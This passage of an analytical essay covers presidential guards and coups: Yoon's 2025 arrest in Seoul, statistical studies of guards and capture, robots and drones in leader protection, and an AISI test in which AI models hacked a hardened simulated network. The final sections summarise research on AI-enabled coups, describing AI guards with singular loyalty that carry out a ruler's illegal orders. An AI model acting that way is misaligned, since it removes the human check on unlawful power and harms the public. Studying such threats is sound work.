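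A guard who shielded Yoon could still find lawyers who thought he was right. Yoon's side argued that the investigators had no authority over insurrection cases, and in March 2025 a court ordered his release partly because it considered that question unsettled. The Supreme Court settled it only in July 2026. It held that the agency had the authority and had carried out the search warrant lawfully, according to Yi Mi-ryeong (이미령, 2026), in *윤석열 체포방해 등 징역 7년 확정…비상계엄 583일만(종합)*.

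The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, could have cleared up the confusion, because he was the service's lawful superior while Yoon was suspended. The investigators asked him to order the service to cooperate, but he did not.

### 3 January

On the morning of 3 January 2025, about 150 investigators and police officers came to the residence, on a hillside in central Seoul. Around a hundred entered the grounds. They got past vehicles parked across the road, and about 200 metres from the house they met more than 200 guards and soldiers standing with linked arms. The soldiers, many of them conscripts, belonged to an army unit that guarded the outer grounds under the service's direction.

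Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court finalizes 7-year sentence for ex-President Yoon* (2026) describes the guards using human shields and bus blockades. There was some scuffling but no shooting. The investigators gave up after about five and a half hours, saying they feared for their people's safety. The police reportedly wanted to arrest Park on the spot, but the investigation office held them back.

Resisting was fairly easy that day. The guards outnumbered their opponents two to one, their chief was giving the orders, and a man in a line of 200 could reasonably expect the authorities to blame the chief rather than him.

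### Twelve days

By 15 January much of this had changed. The police summoned Park for questioning, and on 10 January he resigned and appeared before them. He had said he wanted to avoid bloodshed. His deputy, Kim Seong-hoon, took over and was much more determined to resist. Lee Kwang-woo, who ran the bodyguard division, supported him. Special prosecutors later alleged that Yoon encouraged resistance over lunch on 11 January, telling guards that the mere sight of guns would frighten the police.

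The investigators bypassed the service's leaders and wrote to its officers, warning that anyone who obstructed the warrant risked prosecution, the loss of his job and cuts to his pension. They also promised that officers would not suffer for disobeying an illegal order. This promise may have mattered as much as the threat, because a guard who stood aside could otherwise have feared a charge of neglecting his duty.

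Someone in the service posted a message on its internal network arguing that blocking the warrant was illegal, and Kim reportedly had it taken down. Several managers reportedly told him to resign at a meeting on 12 January. The police obtained a warrant for Kim's arrest. On 14 January the investigators produced a letter from the army unit approving their entry, but the service replied that the unit had no right to admit anyone.

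### 15 January

The police returned before dawn with more than a thousand detectives and about 3,000 other officers to manage the crowds. Several of the detectives came from squads that normally arrested gangsters. The Security Service had about 700 employees in total. About thirty lawmakers from Yoon's party blocked the front gate. In August 2026 special prosecutors indicted four of them for obstruction, according to Yonhap's *4 PPP lawmakers indicted for blocking investigators from detaining ex-President Yoon* (2026).

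Once the detectives got past the lawmakers, they met little resistance. They cut through barbed wire, used ladders to climb over the buses and walked round the next barrier. They met no human wall, and police said that most of the guards had stayed in their waiting rooms or taken leave. Yoon's lawyers negotiated terms for a couple of hours, and the investigators arrested him at 10.33 a.m. He said he had agreed to go to prevent bloodshed.

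The empty road is good evidence that many guards ignored their commanders' wishes. Yoon's explanation would mean that the guards who stayed indoors were following his instructions, not defying anybody, but the detectives had passed the barriers before those negotiations finished, and Kim and Lee had spent days preparing to stop them. It is still unclear from this evidence how many guards refused a direct order and how many avoided being given one.

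Later testimony is weaker evidence, since every guard had a reason to say he had opposed the resistance. In April 2025 staff circulated a petition calling for Kim and Lee to go, reportedly the first in the service's history. By then the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon from office, so signing it took much less courage. The intranet message and the row on 12 January are stronger evidence, because Kim was still in charge and Yoon might have stayed in office.

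### The convictions

Yoon received five years in prison for using the service to obstruct his arrest and for other offences connected with martial law. An appeal court raised the sentence to seven years in April 2026, and the Supreme Court made it final on 9 July. He decided not to take the case to the Constitutional Court, according to Yonhap's *Yoon not to file constitutional appeal against his conviction* (2026). His appeal against a life sentence in the separate insurrection case was still under way in July.

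Also on 9 July, a Seoul court convicted Park, Kim and Lee and sent them straight to prison. Park received four years. He then stopped claiming innocence, and on 28 October the appeal court cut his sentence to three. Seoul Shinmun's *‘尹 체포방해’ 박종준 전 경호처장 항소심서 징역 4년→3년 감형* (2026) reports that the judges considered his remorse and the effect of his resignation on how the service later responded. In effect, they agreed that his leaving had weakened the resistance. Prosecutors had asked for seven years each for Park and Kim, according to Park Min-kyung's (박민경, 2026) *특검, '尹 체포저지' 박종준·김성훈 항소심서 7년 구형*. It is unclear what the appeal court decided about Kim.

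Park's other conviction concerns the service's control of communications. Its officers ran secure phones for Yoon and other officials. After martial law failed, somebody remotely logged several of the phones out, which wiped their data. The trial court acquitted Park of destroying evidence. On 14 October the appeal court sentenced him to a year in prison for approving the deletion, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘尹 비화폰 삭제’ 박종준 전 경호처장, 2심 징역 1년…무죄 뒤집혀* (2026). Either of Park's cases could still go to the Supreme Court if he or the prosecutors appealed in time.

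### What persuaded the guards

A guard deciding whether to resist has to consider how the crisis will end. Suppose he gains $R$ if he resists and the president survives, loses $L$ if he resists and the president falls, and neither gains nor loses by staying in his room. If he thinks the president will survive with probability $p$, resisting pays only when

$$pR>(1-p)L,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{L}{R+L}.$$

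If the gain and the loss are equal, an officer needs to think the president has a better than even chance of prevailing. If the loss is three times the gain, he needs to be at least 75 percent sure. The investigators' letter raised the potential loss, $L$, for every officer in the service. The thousand detectives lowered the president's chance, $p$, at least for that morning, and so did each day Yoon remained impeached.

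A guard's risk of prosecution and chance of success both depend on how many colleagues join him. In a wall of 200 people, each guard's risk is small and he has some hope of succeeding, but twenty people in the same road would be easy to push aside and to identify afterwards. Guards who privately disagreed about Yoon could therefore all stay indoors, as long as each expected most of the others to do the same. They had reason to expect this because colleagues had dissented openly before 15 January. Karakulov's colleagues in the FSO hid their doubts from one another, so they had no such evidence.

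The commander's authority over the guards also mattered. On 3 January the guards followed Park, their chief, who had a plausible legal argument. When the police returned, Kim had been acting chief for only five days, was himself wanted by the police, and had already been told by his own managers to step down. In Niger, Tchiani had spent twelve years choosing and promoting his officers. No Nigerien guardsman is known to have refused to lock up the president, but so little has been made public about the men on duty that a few refusals could easily have gone unrecorded.

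The law influenced the guards in Seoul because they expected courts to be working, and pensions to be payable, whoever won. A guardsman in Niamey had no such expectation. If Tchiani won, no judge would punish the guardsman for obeying, and if Tchiani lost, the guardsman would probably be in trouble whether or not he had received a warning letter. The expected outcome mattered in both capitals, but only in Seoul could a letter from an outside agency change a guard's calculation.

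## What data on coups show about presidential guards

Niger's presidential guards seized their president, and most of South Korea's stood aside while investigators arrested theirs, but a few cases cannot show how much a presidential guard usually matters. Researchers have therefore compared hundreds of coup attempts, starting from old advice to coup plotters.

Luttwak advised plotters to use surprise to send a special squad after the ruler before they turn to the airport or the radio station. The whole force can be small. Time's *How to Seize a Country*, a review of Luttwak's handbook, mentions that 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana, and that 3,500 out of 600,000 put Park Chung-hee in power in South Korea.

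In his 2016 preface, Luttwak adds that plotters now gain little by seizing "the radio station", because even small countries may have a dozen broadcasters and many people get their news from social media. If so, capturing the ruler has become more important. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the plotters failed to capture Erdoğan, and he addressed the public by video call through a journalist's phone.

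Capturing the ruler helps plotters by cutting off his orders and, as Singh would expect, by discouraging his supporters. These effects are hard to separate because one arrest produces both. In Mali in August 2020, soldiers forced President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta at gunpoint to resign on television, and he asked viewers whether he really had a choice.

### 387 coup attempts

In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (online 2023, print 2025), Matthews tested the advice using Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, after removing the self-coups and one entry filed under the wrong country. Of the remaining 387 attempts, 193 succeeded by their seven-day rule.

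Matthews then used news reports, biographies and histories to find out whether the plotters had detained the leader at any point. A leader counts as captured even if he later escaped or the plotters killed him in custody. A leader besieged in his palace does not count if he can still act freely inside it. Capture does not require the coup to succeed, so Gorbachev counts as captured at Foros even though the plotters lost.

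The data on guards come from Erica De Bruin, who defines presidential guards as small, elite units that protect the executive and other members of the regime. They must also be based in or near the capital and be outside the regular army's chain of command. Turkey's Presidential Guard Regiment would probably not count, because it is part of the army. A ruler recorded as having no guard may still have had a few bodyguards.

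Matthews used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while the others stay fixed. He controlled for whether a general led the coup, whether the country was a democracy, the size of its army and its spending per soldier. He also controlled for national income and growth, recent revolutions, the time since the last coup and the Cold War. The fullest models also included the number of other forces the ruler kept to counterbalance the army.

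| Predicted outcome | Circumstances | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coup succeeds | Plotters capture the leader | About 84% |
| Coup succeeds | Plotters do not capture him | 25.2% |
| Plotters capture the leader | No guard unit | 55.6% |
| Plotters capture the leader | Guard unit | 28.1% |
| Plotters led by a general capture the leader | No guard unit | 68.8% |
| Plotters led by a general capture the leader | Guard unit | 39.3% |

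Coup plotters capture leaders who have a guard unit about half as often as leaders who don't. When a general leads the coup, the gap is just as wide in percentage points, but generals still capture guarded leaders about two times in five.

The number of other counterbalancing forces had no clear relationship with capture or success. Matthews suggests that a ruler benefits more from having the right force for a task than from having many forces. But he had data on these forces for fewer coups, so he could have missed a real effect.

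Two of his examples show how a guard can help. In November 1960 rebel officers in Saigon seized the broadcasting stations and army headquarters and closed the airport, but President Ngo Dinh Diem's guards held the palace until two loyal divisions arrived. The guards could hardly have held out for long without those divisions. In August 1975 Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the president of Bangladesh, had a militia of about 30,000 men but no guard unit. Soldiers shot two attendants, broke through the gates of his house and killed him, while others confined the militia to its bases.

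### The guards who joined the plot

When Matthews analysed capture, he left out every coup that the guards had helped to plan. This made sense because he wanted to find out whether guards can stop a capture squad, but it means that his results show what loyal guards do and can't be used to predict whether a ruler's guards will be loyal. Niger's 2023 coup falls outside the period he studied, but it is the type he excluded. Bazoum's home was inside the guard's base, according to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023).

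The exclusion may also make loyal guards look more effective than they are. Plotters who can recruit the guard have good reason to, and the comparison then excludes their coups. The remaining plots against guarded rulers come from people who failed to recruit the guards or did not dare to ask. These plotters may have had fewer allies and worse information in general, and might have failed to catch the ruler even if his guards had done nothing.

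There is a smaller bias in the other direction. Matthews excluded guards who helped plan the coup, but presumably kept those who stood aside during it or changed sides once the shooting started. If so, guards who fight for the leader are more effective than his average suggests.

He also left out coups launched while the leader was abroad, so he probably excluded the army's 1966 coup against Nkrumah, who was on a trip to Asia at the time.

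### Cause and selection

Capturing the leader may help plotters win, but they may also capture him because they are already winning, since a president whose army has deserted him has fewer places to hide. Arrests in the first ten minutes and on the second evening are coded the same way in the data. The gap between 25 and 84 percent therefore probably overstates the effect of capture. Knowing the exact time of each arrest would help to separate cause from effect, but for many of these coups it may be impossible to find.

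It is similarly hard to isolate the effect of a guard, because a ruler cautious enough to create one may also have better informers and a safer house. Matthews could control for the size of the army but not for a ruler's caution.

Plotters choose when to strike, and Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that they do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. On this account, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept rather than the strength of the regimes they attack, which Capozza believes is why it stays near one half even as coups become rarer. *Coups and Regimes* also treats coup attempts as self-selected. Yoon's guards faced a choice similar to the plotters' when they weighed the chance of winning against the consequences of losing.

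Suppose a new guard cuts a colonel's chance of carrying out a successful coup from 55 to 35 percent, and he gives up the idea. The guard has protected the ruler, but there is no failed coup to record. If Capozza is right, comparing only coups that took place could miss much of what guards achieve.

Matthews tried to allow for this with a two-stage model that first estimates whether a coup takes place, then whether the plotters capture the leader. He also tried a different list of coups and made comparisons within countries. His main results held in nearly all of these checks, which makes it less likely that they were a fluke. But no model can fully correct for information plotters had that historians lack.

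Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compared six lists of coup attempts, whose success rates range from about 40 to 51 percent. One of them, Singh's, has 238 successes in 471 attempts. When Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz built their own list of military coups, they dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's cases and added 37 others.

Albrecht and colleagues also found that coups from the top of the military hierarchy succeed much more often than those from the middle or bottom. They put the head of a republican guard in the top group. Coups led by guard chiefs, which Matthews left out of his analysis of capture, may therefore be unusually dangerous. This evidence is only indirect, because the top group also includes defence ministers and army chiefs.

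### How disloyal would guards have to be?

Matthews's figures allow a rough calculation of how much disloyalty would cancel the benefit of having a guard. It is an illustration and not one of his findings. If the chance of capture is $c$, the chance that a coup succeeds is

$$0.84c+0.252(1-c).$$

The coup succeeds about 58 percent of the time without a guard ($c$ = 0.556) and about 42 percent of the time with a loyal guard ($c$ = 0.281).

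Now suppose that the guards join the plot in a share $d$ of all attempts, and that the plotters then always capture the ruler. Those coups succeed 84 percent of the time, and the guard's benefit disappears when

$$0.84d+0.42(1-d)=0.58,$$

which gives a $d$ of about 0.38. Guards would have to turn in roughly 38 percent of attempts before the ruler would have done as well without them. For coups led by generals, the same method gives 49 percent.

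The calculation assumes that Matthews's correlations are causal and that a guard affects a coup's chance of success only by changing the chance that the ruler is captured. It also assumes that coups are equally frequent with and without a guard, and that a ruler caught by his own guards is as useful to plotters as any other captured ruler.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If disloyal guards caught the ruler only 80 percent of the time, guards would have to turn on him in 53 percent of attempts. If disloyal guards always caught him but only 60 percent of their coups succeeded, because the army often turned on the guards as it did in Burkina Faso in 2015, the figure would be 88 percent. If loyal guards seem effective partly because they face weak plotters, and the true chance of capture with a guard is 40 percent, the figure falls to 26 percent.

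The number of coup attempts also matters. Even if every presidential guard were loyal, having one would bring no net benefit if it provoked almost 40 percent more attempts.

### Fewer successes, more attempts

The main finding of De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) is that coups succeed less often against rulers who counterbalance. Weak armies do not seem to explain this, because military strength correlates only weakly with either counterbalancing or coup success.

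In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2020) also tested whether counterbalancing provokes new coup attempts. According to The Strategy Bridge, she found that creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. She concedes that rulers might instead create new forces because they already expect a coup. Rulers may also wait for a safer moment to create them. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online in 2025) examines how failed coups affect counterbalancing.

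De Bruin found that new militias and intelligence services were associated with more coup attempts the next year, but she found no statistically significant change after rulers created presidential guards or militarised police. This is mildly reassuring for rulers who want a guard, but coups are rare and new guards are rarer still, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. One of her case studies is also less reassuring, because Nkrumah created a presidential guard and the army still overthrew him.

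Shrinking a presidential guard can also be dangerous. ADF reports that Bazoum had cut his guard from 2,000 men to about 700 before it seized him.

De Bruin cites the Dominican coup of 1965 as an example of a coup that turned into a civil war. Matthews uses the same coup to show how an arrest discourages resistance. After the plotters seized the country's leader, Donald Reid Cabral, most of the armed forces stayed passive, and the police joined the rebels or threw off their uniforms. Both descriptions can be true, because the arrest removed Reid Cabral from power without settling who would replace him.

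A reviewer for PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, was "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and considered this consistent with De Bruin's findings. De Bruin does find that counterbalancing helps rulers survive coup attempts when they do occur.

Luttwak has more faith in rival forces. He blames Chun Doo-hwan's 1979 coup on South Korea's decision two years earlier, under American pressure, to merge the security agencies of its army, navy and air force into the Defense Security Command. He says the coup "could not have happened" with three competing agencies. That is too confident, since Park still had two other security services to balance the new Command until Kim Jae-gyu's attack left both without a leader.

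### What a ruler does not know

Formal models help explain why some guards stay loyal and others do not, which Matthews's data cannot show. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how strong his enemies are can always find a mix of rewards and restrictions that keeps his commander loyal. A ruler who knows less about their strength than his commander does has only bad options. If he prepares for a weak enemy, the force stays loyal but cannot cope with a strong one. If he prepares for a strong enemy, he risks a rebellion, so he holds back some resources, and the force may be both disloyal and too weak for its job.

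McMahon and Slantchev argue that rulers should choose competent agents. They reason that a ruler has to pay for weapons but not for competence, so he does better with a good officer and fewer weapons than with an incompetent officer who wastes them. Other theorists have suggested choosing less able agents, because an able one is more likely to notice that the enemy is weak and that betrayal is safe. The case for competence seems even stronger for bodyguards, since an incompetent guard commander may let a capture squad through the gate even if he is loyal.

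In a correction to their article, McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found that coups are less likely during wars and international crises. The finding fits their claim that a serious threat keeps soldiers loyal. Coups may also be less likely then because soldiers at the front are too far from the palace to seize it, which is not true of a palace guard.

Matthews found that coups are less likely to succeed soon after a revolution, which fits Meng and Paine's argument about regimes founded in rebellion. China's Communist Party won power in a civil war, so its leaders may owe some of their safety to that history rather than to the Central Guard Bureau.

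### Guards from abroad

A ruler who distrusts his own countrymen can hire foreigners. Saudi Arabia's king recruited Pakistani troops as royal guards and for other roles after purging princes and other powerful figures between 2017 and 2019. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023) argue in *The dictator’s legionnaires* that such recruits depend on the ruler for their pay and status and have few local friends who might draw them into a plot. They would also struggle to govern if they seized power, because hardly anyone would follow them.

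The main example is Idi Amin's Uganda, where foreigners came to make up about three-quarters of the security forces. When discontented officers captured much of the capital in 1974, Amin's personal guard, under a commander from Zaire, and the Marine Regiment, under a Sudanese commander, helped defeat them.

Mehrl and Escribà-Folch tested whether autocracies that recruited foreign soldiers faced fewer coup attempts, using data from 1946 to 2010. Coup attempts occurred in 6.2 percent of the country-years they studied. The risk was 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points lower with foreign recruitment, depending on the model, which is a large difference given the low base rate. Popular uprisings were also less common, perhaps because people expected foreign soldiers to be more willing to shoot at them.

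The result is less certain than these numbers suggest, because it lost statistical significance in some of the additional checks. It also concerns whole armed forces, so a country counts if it has an open policy of recruiting at least 100 foreigners for six months or more, whether they guard the palace or a distant border. The estimate therefore cannot show how much safer a ruler would be with foreign bodyguards.

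Bodyguards are also different because they can help plotters without having a following. Foreign infantry officers could not easily rule a country, but a foreign guard commander could hand the president over to a local general and then leave.

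## Robots, drones and AI in leader protection by late 2026

The machines that protect leaders today are mostly cameras, sensors and jammers, and people still do nearly all the stopping, searching and arresting. Foreign guards appeal to rulers because they have few local friends, and machines might seem even better suited to the job because they have no personal ties.

The best evidence is about the US Secret Service, which guards the president, because American budget requests, privacy assessments and inspectors' reports are public. Russia, China and North Korea publish almost no such documents, so their guards may use machines that outsiders don't know about.

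### Watching visitors and staff

The Secret Service has turned an old White House camera network into a searchable system called HELIX. According to HSToday's *DHS Privacy Assessment Reveals Scope of Secret Service HELIX Surveillance System*, HELIX combines facial recognition, number-plate data and video-analysis software. FedScoop reports that it also draws on existing image collections, and that the Department of Homeland Security's chief privacy officer approved it in 2026. The approval does not settle whom the service may monitor or how long it may keep the information.

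HELIX should let one officer run searches that once required a team to review hours of recordings. Someone still has to decide whether a match is correct and approach the suspect in person.

Twenty-five officers of the service's Uniformed Division are testing a second tool, a facial recognition phone app called Sentry, according to Biometric Update's *Secret Service tests mobile FRT app as federal biometric policing expands*. The trial may conflict with a 2024 privacy assessment, which said the service could not analyse live video and would not buy a device to do it.

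People also still guard the entrances. Prosecutors say a man with a shotgun tried to attack the White House Correspondents' Dinner on 25 April 2026. Circuit Magazine reports that he hit an agent's protective vest but got no further than a checkpoint about 120 yards from the podium. He has pleaded not guilty.

The clearest report of machines monitoring a leader's own staff comes from the leaked dossier, which describes surveillance systems in the homes of people who work for Putin. Watching dozens of households around the clock would take a lot of people. Software like HELIX could greatly reduce that number by picking out unfamiliar faces and cars, but there is no good evidence that the FSO uses it this way. In China, bodyguards do this kind of monitoring in person by reporting on the leaders they protect.

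### Robot dogs

In November 2024 a four-legged robot appeared on patrol at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's home in Florida. It was a Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, with "DO NOT PET" written on its legs. According to BBC's *‘Do not pet’*, the Secret Service's robot dogs carry no weapons and either follow a preset route or are controlled remotely. They have cameras and other sensors, and belong to a robotics programme that the service had shown at a NATO summit that July (NewsNation's *Robotic dogs are patrolling Mar-a-Lago to help protect Trump, Secret Service confirms*).

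A robotic dog can patrol a dull stretch of fence at night and send back pictures, but a person has to deal with any intruder. Neavling's *Robotic Dogs Deployed by Secret Service to Guard Trump’s Mar-a-Lago Estate* describes footage of an agent walking beside the robot, so it did not free up an agent on that patrol.

More warlike machines have appeared at parades and arms fairs. China displayed four-legged "robot wolves" at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. At a fair near Moscow in 2022, a Russian firm exhibited a robot dog with a grenade launcher on its back, which observers soon recognised as a commercial Chinese model. In March 2025 Kim Jong Un watched a test of attack drones that North Korean state media said used AI. These events are evidence of what the three governments want to have, or want to be seen to have, but none of them links an armed robot to the Central Guard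 Bureau, the FSO or the Guard Command.

### Defence against drones

Drones have changed leader protection more than robots have. Kim's guards use drone detectors and vehicles that jam communications. In Russia, the FSO quietly strengthened the protection of Putin's residences in 2026 as the threat of Ukrainian drone strikes grew, according to Intelligence Online's *Le FSO élargit le périmètre de protection des résidences de Vladimir Poutine* (2026).

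The Secret Service flies its own military-grade surveillance drones. By July 2025, its deputy director, Matt Quinn, had said that it could stop hostile drones as well as detect them (DroneXL, 2025). Quinn considers a serious drone threat in the United States "a matter of time" (SAN's *The Secret Service has a new problem*). In April 2026 the director, Sean Curran, told a congressional committee that the service was looking for the first time at weapons that physically destroy drones, which it had not yet used, according to Nextgov's *Secret Service is embracing new solutions to combat malicious drones, director says* (2026).

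Defending against drones has the strongest case for automation, because guards may not have time to ask a superior. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last kilometre in 50 seconds.

But the equipment's effectiveness has so far depended on the skill of its operators. The gunman who shot Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024 had flown a drone over the site that afternoon. The Secret Service had a counter-drone system there, but the man running it was inexperienced and technical support came late. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that the service had missed a chance to prevent the attack, according to FedScoop's *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report*.

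This equipment has not reduced the Secret Service's demand for staff. The agency raised its hiring goals in its fiscal 2027 budget request, according to Federal News Network's *Secret Service budget request amps up hiring goals* (2026). The request included 50 more technical law enforcement staff, on top of about 116.

The Secret Service's counter-sniper team was 73 percent below the strength it needed when the inspector general examined it, and a new officer needs about three years to qualify for the team (WEIS Radio's *Secret Service counter sniper team faces ‘chronic understaffing,’ DHS IG finds*). An agency so short of marksmen would have good reason to use armed machines if it thought they could do the job. It may also be holding back because few politicians would want to defend the use of a robot that shot someone at a rally.

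### Taking prisoners in Ukraine

The closest thing to a robot garrison is in Ukraine. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade used ground robots and drones, without infantry, to attack Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had used machines to take prisoners in the same region.

Operators from Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade first hit Russian fortifications with small attack drones and with ground robots carrying anti-tank mines, according to the brigade's account in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). When another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside surrendered to avoid being blown up. The brigade said Ukrainian forces took positions that had withstood two earlier assaults by neighbouring units.

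The number of prisoners is uncertain. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* describes two survivors, who wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that seventeen men came out after a robot fired a rocket and broadcast the message "Surrender or die." Militarnyi's version is closer to the brigade's statement and is safer to rely on.

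In either version, aerial drones guided the prisoners to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took charge of them, so the machines never had anyone in custody in the ordinary sense. Ukrainian infantry entered the position only after the surrender, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

In January 2026 three more Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. The Lowy Institute says this was probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, perhaps because the July surrender relied so heavily on aerial drones. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says more than 100 Russians surrendered that winter because of unmanned systems of all kinds. Fedorov is a leading promoter of these systems, and his figure is hard to check.

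The prisoners in these Ukrainian reports cooperated because they expected to die otherwise. The threat of death would be less useful in a palace coup, where the plotters may need a live president to sign something. None of the machines in the reports could have wrestled a captive to the floor, as guards did in Beijing in 1976 when Wang Hongwen broke free and threw himself at Ye Jianying.

### How many people stood behind each robot?

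The best example of a robot holding ground also comes from the summer of 2025. A tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun defended a road junction against repeated Russian attacks for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). The vehicle cost between $10,000 and $30,000. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps carried out the operation and called it fully robotic.

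"Robotic" here means that no soldier was at the junction. A remote operator controlled the vehicle, and drones overhead sent him the positions of any Russians they detected. The corps has not given the size of the whole team, but keeping one operator and one drone pilot on duty at all times in eight-hour shifts would take at least six people a day, plus others to reload the gun, charge the batteries and repair the vehicle. Keeping two human sentries at the same junction would also take six people a day. The robot kept soldiers out of danger, which is a very good reason to use it, but it may not have saved any staff.

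The July surrender must have required even larger crews, with separate pilots for the attack drones, the ground robots and the drones that guided the prisoners. The reports name the unit but don't give the number of people who took part.

Robots save labour when they carry supplies. The 3rd Assault Brigade reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes in a month by ground robot, and one of its colonels says robots handle 70 percent of its frontline logistics. According to 404 Media, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed in 2026 that Ukraine's ground robots had carried out 22,000 missions in three months. Andriy Biletskyi, the commander of the 3rd Army Corps, thinks units that make full use of robots could need up to 30 percent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. He may be optimistic, since his corps has the most publicised robots.

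The Lowy Institute also listed the robots' drawbacks. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions they fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough ground. They need satellite links, with radio as a backup. Some have software to help the operator find targets, but self-driving systems are still in development. Soldiers still have to clear trenches and buildings.

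Robots would be easier to operate at a palace than at the front because the roads are smooth, the distances are short and a cable can carry the signal. But fighting for a palace means going from room to room, and Ukraine still uses infantry for that.

### Security against takeover

A guard force of machines also needs a network to carry its orders and pictures, and an intruder who gained control of that network might not have to fight the machines. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is the nearest recent evidence. It covers a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a well-defended simulated network without human help.

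The network, called Zero Energy, belonged to a fictional company doing secret commercial research. AISI took five months to build it, with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier test networks, but not in this one. The models started with a computer connected to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the network's research section.

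GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours. AISI reported in April that the best model at the time had beaten a much weaker test network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

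The conditions favoured the attackers in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking by the public versions of the models.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- One of the usual Windows security features was off, and the software lacked the latest updates.
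- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The test network was also small, with no real users and no connection to cloud services, and AISI points out that most companies' networks are different. A guard service's network might be more like the test network, because a service worried about spies would probably keep its systems on its own premises. But it should also have staff watching for intruders, and connecting a computer to the network in the first place might be much harder for an outsider, though less so for an insider.

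AISI did not test robots, cameras or any guard service's equipment, so the result is indirect evidence about them. The setup mistake may be the most relevant part. Specialists spent five months securing a small network, had other specialists review it, and still left an opening they did not know about. A protection service with thousands of cameras, gates and vehicles would be unlikely to do better. It could use the same models to look for its own mistakes, but it would have to fix them before an attacker found them.

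### What a ruler could automate today

Machines can already help with all five of a guard's jobs, to very different degrees.

| Job | What machines can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Search for faces and number plates; detect drones | Judge what the signs mean and decide whom to tell |
| Control of access | Check identities; patrol a fixed route | Search visitors and stop those who refuse |
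| Armed defence | Disable drones; fire a gun by remote control | Aim or approve the shot, reload, clear rooms |
| Communications | Carry and encrypt calls | Install the equipment, repair it and decide who may use it |
| Custody | Guide people who have already surrendered | Restrain, search and move everyone else |

Automation can save the most guards on perimeter duty. Suppose a residence has ten outside posts with two guards at each, in three shifts, or 60 guards a day. With cameras and patrol robots, each shift might need only four people in a control room and a response team of eight, or 36 people a day. These numbers are invented, and the service would have to add some mechanics, but the example suggests that a rich and careful ruler could cut the perimeter guard by perhaps a third while keeping nearly all of his close bodyguards.

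A garrison would be harder to shrink. Robots could bring it ammunition and hold some roadblocks under remote control, as the one in Ukraine held its junction. They could not search a ministry or take over a television station whose staff had locked the doors. A general who sent home most of his infantry today would still have firepower but would have trouble occupying a building or arresting the people inside it.

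## Who could arrest or protect a leader guarded by machines

No machine in use in 2026 could wrestle a prisoner to the floor or clear a building, so a leader guarded only by machines is still hypothetical. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what might happen if AI surpassed the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and robots could fully replace soldiers.

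### Guards that never change sides

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and their reluctance to obey illegal ones has been an important check on power. An AI system with singular loyalty, built to obey one person or small group above the law and any public office, would remove that check.

The argument is strong for bodyguards, because most of the pressures that influenced guards in earlier coups worked on people who had something to lose or gain. Investigators in Seoul threatened officers' pensions, Niger's guard commander was reportedly about to lose his job, and Chun Doo-hwan's friends telephoned officers they had known for years. A machine has no pension, job or old friends, and it would ignore a broadcast announcing that the president had fallen unless someone had designed it to respond. Singh's coordination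 game requires players who try to guess what the others will do, and a machine guard force would have none.

Singular loyalty would therefore free a ruler from the guardianship dilemma, because a stronger guard would be no more likely to turn on him. But it would also remove a protection for everyone else, because the guard would help him stage a self-coup. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) warns that as AI replaces officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. It cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the martial law crisis of December 2024.

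A ruler might acquire such machines without planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a country facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they obey him. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders.

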